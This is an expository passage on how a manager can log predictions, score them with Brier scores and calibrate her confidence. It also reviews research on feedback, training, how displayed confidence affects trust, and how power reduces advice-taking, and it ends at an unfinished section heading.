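1. Before discussing a decision, the manager writes down a prediction, the probability that it is right and a date for checking it. For a launch, she might write: "This product will cover its costs within two years. 90%. Check in March 2029."
2. She asks her colleagues for their own predictions and probabilities, and notes who disagreed, what they predicted and why. She then writes down her own probability again.
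3. On the date, she records what happened and scores both of her probabilities.
4. Once she has enough results, she groups her decisions by the probability she stated and works out what share of each group was right.
5. She compares the decisions that someone disputed with those that nobody did.

Three entries might look like this:

| Decision | Her first probability | Colleague's view | Her second probability | Result | Score of second probability |
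|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a lunchbox | 90% | Agrees, 80% sure | 97% | Right | 0.001 |
| Launch a travel mug | 90% | Objects, 80% sure | 69% | Wrong | 0.476 |
| Refuse a desk lamp | 90% | Objects, 80% sure | 69% | Right | 0.096 |

The desk lamp has a result only because the company tried selling it in one town. Without such trials, the log will leave out most mistaken refusals, as ordinary feedback does.

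The manager can compare the scores of her first and second probabilities to see whether listening to her colleague improved her judgment. She should also score his predictions on the same decisions, because she needs his track record to decide how much his next objection should count.

### The Brier score

The scores in the table are *Brier scores*, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed the measure for weather forecasts in 1950. For each decision, the manager takes the probability she gave to being right, subtracts 1 if she was right or 0 if she was wrong, and squares the result. Her overall score is the average:

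Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A score of 0 means she was certain and right every time, and a score of 1 means she was certain and wrong every time. Anyone can score 0.25 by saying 50% about everything.

Squaring the distance between her probability and the outcome gives her a reason to report her certainty honestly. Suppose she has a 69% chance of being right in a dispute. If the score were just the distance, she would average 0.43 by saying 69% and 0.31 by saying 100%, so she would do best by exaggerating. With squared distances, she averages 0.21 by saying 69% and 0.31 by saying 100%, and 69% gives her the lowest average of any probability.

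The table gives her scores for 100 decisions. As in the section on how far a disagreement should move someone, she is right on 72 of the 74 decisions her colleague agrees with and on 18 of the 26 he objects to.

| What she says | Score when he agrees | Score when he objects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% every time | 0.027 | 0.302 | 0.098 |
| 90% every time | 0.032 | 0.256 | 0.090 |
| 97% when he agrees, 85% when he objects | 0.026 | 0.238 | 0.081 |
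| 97% when he agrees, 69% when he objects | 0.026 | 0.213 | 0.075 |

She improves her score by 0.008 by saying 90%, her true average, instead of 99%. She improves it by another 0.015 when she treats disputed decisions separately. Her score would still round to 0.075 if she kept saying 99% whenever her colleague agreed and changed only her disputed decisions to 69%. Nearly all the room for improvement is in the 26 decisions he objects to. On those, she scores worse by saying 90% than she would by saying 50%, which would mean she had no idea whether she was right.

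*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) splits the Brier score into three parts that explain this pattern. The first is the calibration error, which adds 0.008 to the manager's score when she says 99% and nothing when she says 90%. The second is *resolution*, which measures how far the results differ between decisions with different stated probabilities. If she says 90% about everything, her resolution is zero, but if she says 97% for safe decisions and 69% for doubtful ones, it is 0.015. The third part is 0.09, the score that someone who is right 90% of the time gets by saying 90% every time.

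Mellers and colleagues use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. They add the squared error for the event happening to the squared error for it not happening, so someone who says 90% and is right scores 0.02 instead of 0.01. Halving their scores makes them comparable with the manager's.

### How many decisions it takes

The log will say little about disputed decisions at first, because there won't be many of them. If the manager is right in a share p of disputes and has logged n of them, the *standard error*, the typical gap between the share in her log and the true share, is:

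standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

With 20 disputed decisions and a true rate of 69%, the standard error is about 10 points, so the share in her log will fall between about 49% and 89% roughly 95% of the time. Twenty disputes therefore can't reliably distinguish a manager who is right in 69% of disputes from one who is right in half of them, or from one who is right in disputes nearly as often as she is overall. To get the standard error down to 5 points, she would need 86 disputes, or about 330 decisions if her colleague objects to 26 in every 100.

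Comparing overall Brier scores also takes many decisions. After 100 decisions, the expected gap between saying 90% every time and saying 97% or 69% depending on the decision is 0.015, with a standard error of about 0.010. The gap reaches twice its standard error after about 180 decisions. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), researchers often need 100 or more judgments to estimate one person's miscalibration.

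Testing a claim of near certainty takes far fewer decisions. If the manager says 99% about 30 decisions and is wrong on three of them, she is almost certainly overconfident, since someone who really is right 99% of the time would make three or more mistakes in only about one in 300 such sets. She could therefore learn something useful within a year.

Meanwhile, she can borrow from similar cases. She starts with a rate from elsewhere, decides how many of her own disputes it is worth, and combines it with her results:

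estimate = (k × borrowed rate + disputes she got right) / (k + disputes so far)

k is the number of disputes the borrowed rate counts as. Suppose she starts with 69% and counts it as 20 disputes. If she then gets only 4 of her first 10 disputes right, her estimate is (13.8 + 4) / 30, or 59%. Dropping straight to 40% would put too much trust in ten results. If her total reaches 16 right out of 40, her estimate falls to 50%, and her own record counts for twice as much as the borrowed rate.

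Instead of the calculated 69%, she could use the rate from her disputes with other colleagues, or from the logs of other managers who launch similar products. The more the cases resemble hers, the higher k should be. She can also find past disputes in old emails and minutes, if someone wrote down the objection at the time.

She can also get results sooner by making several predictions about each decision, such as first-quarter sales, the number of complaints and whether the supplier will deliver on time. Three predictions about one launch are weaker evidence than one prediction about each of three launches, because the outcomes are related. A product that sells badly at first, for example, will probably also miss its two-year target. These early predictions also measure her calibration only on those questions, which may be easier to answer than whether the product will cover its costs.

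### Hard questions and easy ones

People tend to be too sure of their answers to hard questions and often not sure enough of their answers to easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, point out that hard questions leave more room for overconfidence. Someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so any confidence above 50% is too high. Someone who is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by at most two percentage points, but underconfident by much more.

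The manager can show this effect even if her average confidence matches how often she is right. If she is 90% confident in every decision, she is about 7 points too low on the decisions her colleague agrees with and about 21 points too high on the ones he disputes. These errors cancel out, so a check of her overall calibration would miss them.

Some evidence suggests that people who are usually right can be underconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on the populations of large cities. On true-or-false questions, such as whether one city was larger than another, the analysts were initially right about 80% of the time but underconfident. They were heavily overconfident when asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Across tests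 before and after a training course, their confidence averaged 12 points too low on the true-or-false questions and 34 points too high on the ranges. Both tasks drew on the same knowledge, so being underconfident on one kind of question does not protect a person from being overconfident on another.

But a manager shouldn't assume that she is underconfident about routine decisions. The volunteers in the forecasting tournament that Mellers and colleagues describe were somewhat overconfident at every level of confidence, including the highest.

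Some researchers think the hard-easy effect is largely a product of how psychologists analyse their data. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, name Juslin, Winman and Olsson among those who have argued that statistical artefacts explain the overconfidence seen in experiments.

Researchers who sort questions by how people did on them can make well-calibrated people look miscalibrated. Suppose each of the manager's decisions has an 80% chance of being right and she says she is 80% sure every time, so she is perfectly calibrated. By luck, she is right on 70% of her decisions in one quarter and 90% in another. Anyone who calls the bad quarter's decisions hard and the good quarter's easy will find her ten points overconfident on hard decisions and ten points underconfident on easy ones.

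Random variation in what people write down has a similar effect. Suppose the manager is right on 90% of a set of similar decisions, but writes 100% on some days and 80% on others, depending on her mood. She will look overconfident on the decisions she marked 100% and underconfident on those she marked 80%, even though her average is right. When researchers use statistical models to remove such errors, they usually find less overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes reply that these corrections depend on the models being true, which nobody has established.

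This dispute matters less to someone keeping a log than to a psychologist explaining the effect. If only 90% of the decisions the manager marks 100% are right, she should treat her next "100%" as 90%, whether a bias or a passing mood made her write it. She should sort her decisions by something she knows before the outcome, such as whether a colleague objected, and not by their results.

### When a good adviser agrees

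Decisions that nobody disputes carry their own risk, because most people are overconfident to begin with and agreement can make them more so. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) note in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that most research on advice looks only at whether people change their best guess. They also measured changes in how sure people were, using the probabilities they gave to all the possible answers. When a good adviser largely agreed with someone, the person barely changed their best guess and so became hardly any more accurate, but they became significantly more confident.

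A rise in confidence is often justified, as when her colleague's agreement takes the manager from 90% to 97%. But if she starts at 97% when she should start at 90%, his agreement takes her above 99%, which is too high. She can check for this in the log by counting mistakes among the undisputed decisions. If 97% is right for those decisions, she should expect about two mistakes in 74. Five or six would suggest that she started too high, or that he makes many of the same mistakes she does.

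Agreement between numerical forecasts deserves less credit than it seems to. Under the assumptions behind the optimal-weight formula, combining the manager's sales forecast with her colleague's cuts her typical error by about 17%, whether the two forecasts are close or far apart. She can therefore narrow her range by that much after consulting him, whether or not he agrees. If she narrows it only when he agrees, she is responding to how reassured she feels. The exception is when she doesn't know how accurate the two of them are, because a close match is then some evidence that they are both good forecasters.

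### What feedback and training achieve

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's guide *Stay calibrated* (2025), when American forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained 80% of the time. Nine doctors made more than 1,500 judgments about whether patients had pneumonia, and when they were 80% sure, they were right only about 20% of the time. The guide attributes the difference to feedback, because the forecasters made thousands of predictions and often learned the results within hours.

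Yet in experiments, telling people the right answers often does little to reduce their overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes asked 114 students to play lawyers predicting whether people in a real survey supported a terminally ill patient's right to end their life. The students knew five facts about each person, such as age and political party, and some could also look up the prediction of a statistical equation that had been right about 77% of the time. They made 120 practice judgments and then 60 test judgments. Half of the students learned the right answer after each practice judgment, but in the test they were about as overconfident as the rest. Among those without the equation, confidence exceeded accuracy by 13 points with feedback and 15 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

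Afterwards, Sieck and Arkes asked the students who had the equation how often they had been right when they disagreed with it. Those who had received no feedback said 61%, and those who had received it said 49%. Both groups had been right only about a quarter of the time, like a manager who overrules someone more accurate than she is.

A second experiment, with 148 paid participants, tested more direct feedback. After the practice judgments, some people saw a bar chart of their average confidence beside the share they got right. They also saw separate charts for the judgments where they agreed with the equation and those where they disagreed, much like step five of the log. The charts had no detectable effect on their overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes suspect that some people dismissed the practice judgments as unusually tricky or ignored the chart.

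Another group in that experiment had to say, after every 40 practice judgments, whether they had been right at least half the time when they differed from the equation. They remained just as overconfident, but in the test they consulted the equation more often and had better Brier scores. A manager who regularly reviews how her disputes turned out might likewise consult her colleague more, even if she feels just as sure of herself.

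The third experiment, with 75 students, made the chart harder to ignore. Those who saw it then had to enter their average confidence and accuracy from memory, say whether they were too sure or not sure enough, and work out how many points to add or take off. The computer made them correct any wrong answers. In the test, they were overconfident by 6 points, compared with 10 for students who had received no feedback.

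Both groups were 74% confident on average in the test, so the students who received the stronger feedback did not end up less sure. They looked at the equation on 68% of judgments, compared with 48% in the other group, and were right on 68%, compared with 64%. Their overconfidence fell mostly because they looked at the equation more often and became more accurate. But they still greatly overestimated how often they had been right when they overruled the equation.

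Later studies also suggest that weak feedback isn't enough. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another which of two cities was larger and how sure they were. Some learned whether each answer was right. Others also received a score for each answer and were told at the end of each round how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

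Training has a better record among volunteers who want to forecast well. Mellers et al. and Moore et al. both studied the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers predicted world events for a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to training of an hour or less that taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Mellers et al. found that the training improved both accuracy and calibration in each of the first two years.

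Moore and colleagues analysed nearly half a million forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. Among people who worked alone, those without training were 64.9% confident on average and right 60.7% of the time, while those with training were 63.5% confident and right 61.5% of the time. Overconfidence was roughly half as large with training, 2.0 points against 4.3, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year. The gain was modest in absolute terms because these forecasters were already well calibrated.

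Even these forecasters were overconfident when they felt certain. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but those made with 100% confidence came true only 84% of the time. Forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. All of them received Brier scores, so the study can't show how much training would help without regular scoring. They were also unusually well educated and committed, and their questions had clear answers, which many office decisions lack.

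A reanalysis of the tournament is less encouraging. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 newcomers who received the training with 199 who didn't. The trained forecasters' written explanations used more of the reasoning taught in the course, but their forecasts were not reliably more accurate. The sample was much smaller than in the original studies, so the reanalysis could easily have missed a modest benefit.

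It is also unclear whether training teaches people when to doubt themselves or just makes them less sure of everything. Kelly and Mandel tested intelligence analysts who took a commercial course of three or four hours, which taught techniques such as imagining that an answer was wrong and explaining why. After the course, the analysts' 90% ranges were much better calibrated, but they became even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Improvement on one task did not go with improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence. The study had no untrained group for comparison, but practice alone is hard to accept as an explanation for opposite effects on the two tasks.

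*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a trial published in November 2026, supports the same conclusion. It tested 300 novices on judging the probability that white blood cells shown in images were cancerous. They practised with an AI system that was right about 94% of the time, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the system's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, which were mostly close to certain, and a third saw only its verdicts.

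Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with their calibration error falling by about a third. They did not improve more than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones, which suggests that they had mostly learned to be less extreme. An expert who is nearly always right, and says so, may therefore be a poor model for a beginner. Copying a cautious colleague's tone might help the manager on disputed decisions but could make her too hesitant about routine ones.

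So the manager should correct her confidence only where her log shows that it is wrong. Like the students in the third experiment, she can write down from memory how sure she was on disputed decisions and how many she got right, then check both against the log and work out the correction. Suppose she was 88% sure on average and got 13 of 20 right. If she counts the borrowed rate of 69% as another 20 disputes, she can estimate that she is right on 67% of disputed decisions, so she should take about 21 points off her usual confidence the next time someone objects. She should leave her confidence on undisputed decisions alone unless their results give her a reason to change it.

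### How a log goes wrong

Many predictions are too vague to score. If the manager writes that a product "should do well" or "has a good chance", she can count almost any result as a success. The tournament's questions were specific enough to score. One was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011.

Putting a number on her confidence also helps her decide. Suppose a successful product earns the company $300,000 and a failed one loses $500,000. The launch is worth making only if its chance of success is above 62.5%. At 69%, the company would gain about $52,000 on average, and at 50% it would lose $100,000. If she says only that she is "fairly confident", her estimate could be above or below 62.5%.

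Moore and colleagues note that people may avoid clear probabilities because they fear blame when something goes wrong. If the manager says 69% and the product fails, a critic could call her wrong, even though she expected forecasts like this one to fail about three times in ten. They argue that a forecaster can defend herself by showing her results over many forecasts, but this works only if she has kept a record of every forecast.

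Even good forecasters sometimes score badly on a question, so one bad score means little. In one tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that someone would die in a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone, although they did better over the whole tournament.

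People can also improve their scores by logging easy cases. Suppose the manager who says 99% about everything and scores 0.098 adds 100 near-certain predictions, such as that the office will open on Monday. If she says 99% about these and is right 99 times, her overall score falls to 0.054, which is better than the 0.075 of someone who handled the real decisions well. Mellers and colleagues let forecasters choose their own questions, so they compared each person's score with those of others who answered the same question. The manager should likewise decide in advance which decisions to log, include every disputed one, and compare scores only on the same set of decisions.

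The manager may also be tempted to change the question after learning the answer, for example by deciding that the two-year test was too strict once a product has failed it. The manager can change the test for future launches, but the old prediction should keep its original wording and date. It helps if other people record the results, ideally including the colleague who objected.

The manager should also keep her original probability unchanged. She may well become surer as the sales figures come in, and she should record that as a new entry. In the tournament, forecasts of 100% came true about 70% of the time when people made them in the first fifth of the time a question was open, but about 90% of the time in the last fifth. She should be judged by the probability she wrote when she approved the launch, because her latest one reflects what she knew just before the result.

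## Showing confidence: when it earns trust and when it loses it

The manager may write 69% in her log without telling anyone. Her colleagues judge how sure she is from what she says, how she says it and how quickly she decides. Whether they come to trust her too much depends largely on whether they find out when she is wrong.

### Why listeners trust a confident speaker

Psychologists call the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge the *confidence heuristic*. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

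Trusting confident people is reasonable as long as people who know more also sound surer. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility* that in many earlier studies the confident advisers tended to be more accurate, so listeners may have been right to follow them.

Suppose half of a company's advisers are right 90% of the time and half 60%. The better ones sound sure in 80% of cases and the weaker ones in 40%. If a listener knows nothing else about an adviser, one who sounds sure has an 80% chance of being right, and one who sounds hesitant has about a 68% chance. But if the weaker advisers learn to sound sure as often as the better ones, the chance is 75% either way, and the listener learns nothing from an adviser's tone. Listeners are slow to allow for this. Zonca and colleagues found that people relied too much on advisers with high average confidence.

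### When nobody checks

Sounding sure helps most when listeners can't tell who is right. In their second experiment, Sah and colleagues asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of five strangers from photographs. An adviser, who had supposedly seen a better photograph, named a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be correct. Advisers' stated confidence averaged either about 95% or about 30%, and at each level some advisers were right about all five strangers and others were wrong about all five.

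Some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and some never did. The rest could give up one of their lottery tickets to find out, though a perfect answer earned only two tickets.

| Weight on advice | Adviser about 95% sure | Adviser about 30% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Results free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Results for a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| No results | 0.93 | 0.60 |

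When the results were free, people followed the accurate advisers much more than the inaccurate ones, and the confident advisers' small advantage could be due to chance. People who never saw results followed the adviser who sounded sure, whether or not that adviser was accurate.

People who could buy the results did so an average of 0.6 times out of five when the adviser sounded sure and 1.6 times when the adviser sounded unsure. So a manager who always sounds certain may also discourage her colleagues from checking her and lose a chance to learn about her mistakes.

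### Caught in a confident error

Listeners can lose trust in a confident speaker once they learn that the speaker was wrong. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, people who saw how accurate the advisers had been gave their lowest ratings to those who had been confident but wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found in 2007 that an error badly damaged the credibility of a confident witness in an imaginary court case, but did much less harm to a witness who had sounded unsure.

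Vullioud and colleagues (2017) explain such penalties by treating a confident statement as a commitment. Listeners accept it partly because the speaker risks losing credibility if it is wrong. If the statement turns out to be wrong, they trust the speaker less.

Other studies found no penalty for overconfidence. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reviews work by Anderson and colleagues (2012), who found that overconfident group members speak first, dominate the conversation and show little deference to others. The rest of the group often treats them as competent. Even when Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) told people how well group members had actually performed, the overconfident members had no lower status (respect and influence) than those who had judged themselves accurately.

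Tenney and colleagues noticed that the studies that found a penalty had used explicit claims, while the others had mostly used posture and tone of voice. They tested whether this explained the different results. In their first experiment, 444 people online chose a partner for a paid round of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Both candidates had already done a practice round.

Half the participants read what the candidates had said about their practice scores. One said he had done better than the vast majority, and the other said he had probably scored below average. The other half watched short videos in which two men talked about where they came from, without mentioning the task. One man spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke in a confident voice, while the other hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. All participants then learned that both candidates had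 scored below average, and rated them again.

| How much people wanted the candidate as a partner (1 to 6) | Before the scores | After the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Said he had done excellently | 4.39 | 2.80 |
| Said he had probably done badly | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Looked and sounded confident | 4.12 | 2.82 |
| Looked and sounded timid | 3.07 | 2.45 |

Among people who read the statements, 68% chose the confident candidate before they saw the scores and 40% did afterwards. Among those who watched the videos, the share fell only from 69% to 67%. A repeat with 201 people and a different task gave almost the same result.

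Both confident candidates lost a lot of support when the scores came out, so a confident manner did not protect the man in the video. The two groups differed mainly in how they treated the cautious candidates. The man who said he had probably done badly kept his full rating because his prediction was right. The timid man in the video had made no prediction, so he got no credit for being realistic. On these figures, the cautious candidates account for about two-thirds of the difference between the written statements and the videos.

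Tenney and colleagues explain the result by *plausible deniability*. Listeners can't tell whether a loud voice means the speaker is 70% or 95% sure, or whether it relates to the task at all, so the speaker can deny having claimed anything. They also tested a confident manner that clearly referred to a claim people could check, and found that overconfidence then hurt the speaker as much as it did when put into words.

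The participants in the first experiments saw strangers for half a minute and learned one score. People who have worked with the manager for years might learn to discount her confident manner, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

If the manager says she is certain that a travel mug will cover its costs within two years and it doesn't, her colleagues can compare the result with what she said, and she is likely to lose credibility. If she is just as certain about refusing a desk lamp, nobody will find out if she was wrong, because the company never sells it. And if she dismisses an objection to the mug without predicting anything, she can later say that she always knew the mug was a risk. She could therefore keep her colleagues' trust for years without being as accurate as they think.

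### Whether speakers tone it down when it costs them

People who sell advice have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments in which advisers were overconfident, and this helped them sell their advice. Competing with other advisers made them even more overconfident. If advisers exaggerate only because customers reward it, we would expect them to stop when customers punish it.

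In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) tested this with 216 people. They predicted whether each of ten stocks would end above or below a given price, and stated their chance of being right, from 50% to 100%. Some did this in private. Others acted as advisers and earned a raffle ticket each time a partner, who saw only their stated confidence, paid to see their prediction.

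The partner was a computer program based on the choices of earlier participants. It favoured confident advisers on the first stock. After that, confidence hurt advisers who had just been wrong and did not help those who had just been right. Other things being equal, after a wrong prediction, an adviser who had said they were 90% sure had about a fifth of the odds of selling the next one that an adviser who had said 60% had.

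The advisers were still more overconfident than the private group on the tenth stock. People who answered in private became slightly less sure after a mistake and the advisers did not, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants were 81% sure on average and right 53% of the time, and advising others added only a few points to that gap. Ten rounds may be too few for people to notice a penalty that varies from one round to the next.

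In a second experiment, 362 people stated their confidence about the same stocks twice, first to a partner they were advising and then privately. The second time, a version of the Brier score rewarded them for honesty. Some stated the chance that they could accurately tell the partner where the price would end up. They gave the partner higher figures than they later gave in private, so they seem to have known they were exaggerating. The others stated the chance that the price would be above or below a given level, and they gave about the same figures both times.

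A third experiment, with 220 people, used the wording that had led people to exaggerate their confidence. Advisers who earned nothing extra when a partner chose them did not exaggerate. This suggests that people inflate their confidence mostly when they think others are judging their ability and they stand to gain by it.

When the manager asks for other people's views, she will probably get a more honest figure by asking "How likely is this product to cover its costs?" than by asking "How sure are you that you're right?" She should also avoid giving the best projects to whoever sounds surest. The participants were strangers online, so these effects may be weaker or stronger among colleagues whose careers depend on each other's opinions.

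### Speed as a signal

People also judge how sure someone is by how long they take to decide. Van de Calseyde, Keren and Zeelenberg (2014) found that observers take a long decision time as a sign of doubt, and that this affects whom they want to work with. The manager who approves a product the same afternoon therefore looks certain, even if she never says so.

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) asked people to judge two men who had each found a wallet full of cash. One decided quickly what to do and the other only after long thought. People thought better of the quick one when both men handed the wallet in, and worse of him when both kept the money. A quick decision suggested that he had not been torn, so people took the choice as a clearer sign of his character.

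This suggests that a leader's quick decision could strengthen people's existing opinion of the choice. Staff who agree with a launch may admire her for not hesitating, while the colleague who objected that morning may conclude that she never considered what he said. But people can easily agree that keeping the wallet is wrong, whereas nobody knows on the day whether a launch is a mistake. Neither study followed a leader whose quick decisions later turned out well or badly, so they can't show whether speed earns lasting trust. Observers may also forgive a quick mistake more easily than a confident prediction that failed, because speed, like posture, involves no explicit claim, but these studies did not test this.

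Observers can also mistake speed for confidence. If the manager is 97% sure about the lunchbox and 69% sure about the travel mug but approves both on the same afternoon, her team can't tell which one she doubts. If she decided quickly about the mug only because the factory needed an answer by five o'clock, she should tell them.

### Stating a firm decision with an honest probability

The manager may worry that people will trust her less if she admits doubt. Sah and colleagues offer some evidence on this, because some of their advisers were right every time but only 30% sure. The table shows how people rated the advisers on qualities such as competence and reliability, and higher ratings are better. In the first experiment, all 184 participants saw results for the first five photographs.

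| What people saw | Adviser about 95% sure | Adviser about 30% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time, first experiment | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Right every time, second experiment | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Wrong every time, first experiment | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Wrong every time, second experiment | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| No results, second experiment | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Sounding unsure lowered an accurate adviser's rating only a little, and in the second experiment the drop could be due to chance. An inaccurate adviser's rating fell by about 0.6 when they sounded sure. If a person's reputation were an average of these ratings, weighted by how often they were right, sounding sure would help only someone who was right more than about 65% of the time on the first experiment's figures, or 81% on the second's. The manager is right 97% of the time when her colleague agrees with her, so she can safely sound sure then. When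 he objects, she is right 69% of the time, and sounding sure would help her little or hurt her. This is a rough guide, because nobody in the experiments rated an adviser who was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

Some listeners prefer a moderately confident speaker even before they see any results. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappears when the situation is highly certain. Colleagues who know how often new products fail may therefore take "I'm certain" as a sign that the manager hasn't understood the risk.

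She can be firm about what the company will do and still be honest about how likely it is to work. A 69% chance is above the 62.5% that makes the launch worthwhile, so she has no reason to hesitate over the decision. She might say, "We're launching the mug in March. I think there's about a 70% chance that it covers its costs within two years. The weak point is the lid, and if returns pass 5% by June, we'll stop." The staff then know that the launch is going ahead and what would end it, and the colleague who objected to the lid knows that his objection changed her estimate. She has also given the odds for the product instead of rating her own ability, and Van Zant's advisers did not exaggerate when confidence was worded that way.

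A leader makes 100 decisions, her colleague objects to 26 of them, and the leader is wrong about 8 of those 26. If she declares herself certain each time, her colleagues will see up to eight explicit predictions fail. If she says she is 69% sure each time, eight failures are about what she told them to expect. Some people will still blame her for a single failure. None of these experiments tested a leader who combined a firm decision with a stated probability.

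Honesty will probably hurt her most with people who will never see the results, such as a client choosing between her and a rival who promises success. Sounding more cautious won't help her there, but she can show the client her record, since the people in the photograph experiment who saw results for free followed the accurate advisers. She can also show her team her log, including the predictions that failed.

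## Being in charge: power, silence and committees that defer

The manager's colleagues listen to how sure she sounds, but they also know that she has a say in their pay, their projects and whether they keep their jobs. Psychologists call this control over other people's outcomes *power*. It can spoil a disagreement because the person who has it may listen less and the people who lack it may hold back.

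### Whether power makes people listen less

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (Kelly See and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, most of whom were still working full-time. Each person rated their own power at work, such as their say over hiring and bonuses, and their confidence in their own judgment. About four coworkers per person rated how much that person took colleagues' opinions into account.

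People who reported more power got slightly lower ratings from coworkers for taking advice. The correlation was −0.09, which could be due to chance. It became −0.12 and statistically significant once the researchers allowed for gender, how long the coworkers had known the person and how good a leader they thought the person was. Even then, someone with clearly more power than average would score only about 0.06 points lower on a six-point scale.

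The true link could be stronger, because participants chose their own raters and the researchers left out the participants' subordinates. The survey also didn't measure accuracy, so some of the powerful people may have been right to rely on their own judgment.

Coworkers gave much better leadership ratings to people who took advice, with a correlation of 0.57. The same coworkers rated both leadership and advice-taking, so they may have rated people they liked higher on both. Still, the result gives a manager little reason to fear that she will lose their respect by changing her mind.

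To test whether power causes people to discount advice, See and colleagues asked 254 adults to estimate the value of the coins in three jars. Some participants then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. Everyone rated their confidence in their estimates, saw someone else's estimates and could revise their own.

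| What people wrote about | Confidence before advice (1 to 7) | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | 4.32 | 0.19 |
| Lacking power | 3.90 | 0.28 |
| Recent meals | 3.96 | 0.26 |

The people who had written about having power were no more accurate than the others, so their extra confidence was unjustified. That confidence explained only a small part of why they moved less toward the advice. The researchers had used the right answers as the advice, so anyone who moved less was bound to finish further from the truth.

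In another experiment, 126 students estimated tuition fees at seven American universities and saw earlier students' answers as advice. Those who had recalled having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and those who had recalled lacking it gave it 0.25. Their final estimates were off by an average of $10,015 and $8,748 respectively, a gap that could be due to chance. Always averaging their own answers with the adviser's would have reduced the error by $1,542 in the first group and $498 in the second, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

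How much accuracy the manager would lose by discounting advice depends on whose advice it is. Suppose that power lowered the weight she gives advice from 0.28 to 0.19. Her sales forecasts are typically off by 1,000 units, and her usual colleague's by 1,500. With his advice, her typical error would rise from about 830 units to 860. If his forecasts were as accurate as hers, it would rise from about 770 to 830.

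### When the adviser is an expert

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, reported that people with power discounted advice from experts as well as from weaker advisers. Their participants wrote about having or lacking power, estimated people's weights or the value of coins in jars, and then saw an adviser's estimates. In one experiment, the expert adviser had been among the top 5% in an earlier session and the ordinary adviser had been average.

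In that experiment, people who had recalled lacking power ignored the ordinary adviser on 31% of their judgments and the expert on only 7%. People who had recalled having power ignored the ordinary adviser on 53% and the expert on 56%. They also reported feeling more competitive when the adviser was an expert. The researchers suggest that powerful people see an expert as a threat to their standing and try to prove that they know better.

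In a further experiment, all 202 participants recalled having power. Some expected to compete with the adviser in a later task and others to cooperate. Those who expected to compete ignored experts and ordinary advisers equally often, on a little under 40% of judgments. Those who expected to cooperate ignored ordinary advisers on 36% of judgments and experts on 15%.

These results warrant caution because of questions about the work of one of the researchers, Francesca Gino. According to Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, in *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, Harvard University put Gino on leave in 2023 after an 18-month investigation and asked for the retraction of four articles she had co-authored, citing concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Those four articles were about other subjects, but Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors report the source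 of the data in their joint papers, lists all four of the 2012 experiments as studies by Gino. The site posts their reports without checking them.

The experiments on power found surprisingly large effects, though this doesn't show that anything is wrong with them. In one, people who recalled having power gave advice a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.63 for people who recalled lacking it. See and colleagues used nearly the same writing exercise and found gaps of only 0.06 and 0.09. Their figures are the safer guide to the size of the effect, and the claim about experts needs a replication by a separate team.

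Both sets of experiments also relied on having participants write a few sentences about a past experience, which is a poor stand-in for years of running a department. The researchers disguised the writing as a study of memory or writing skill, but some participants may have guessed its real purpose and behaved as they thought a boss would. A real manager also has a track record and people who depend on her, either of which could make her more careful.

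### Power as a responsibility

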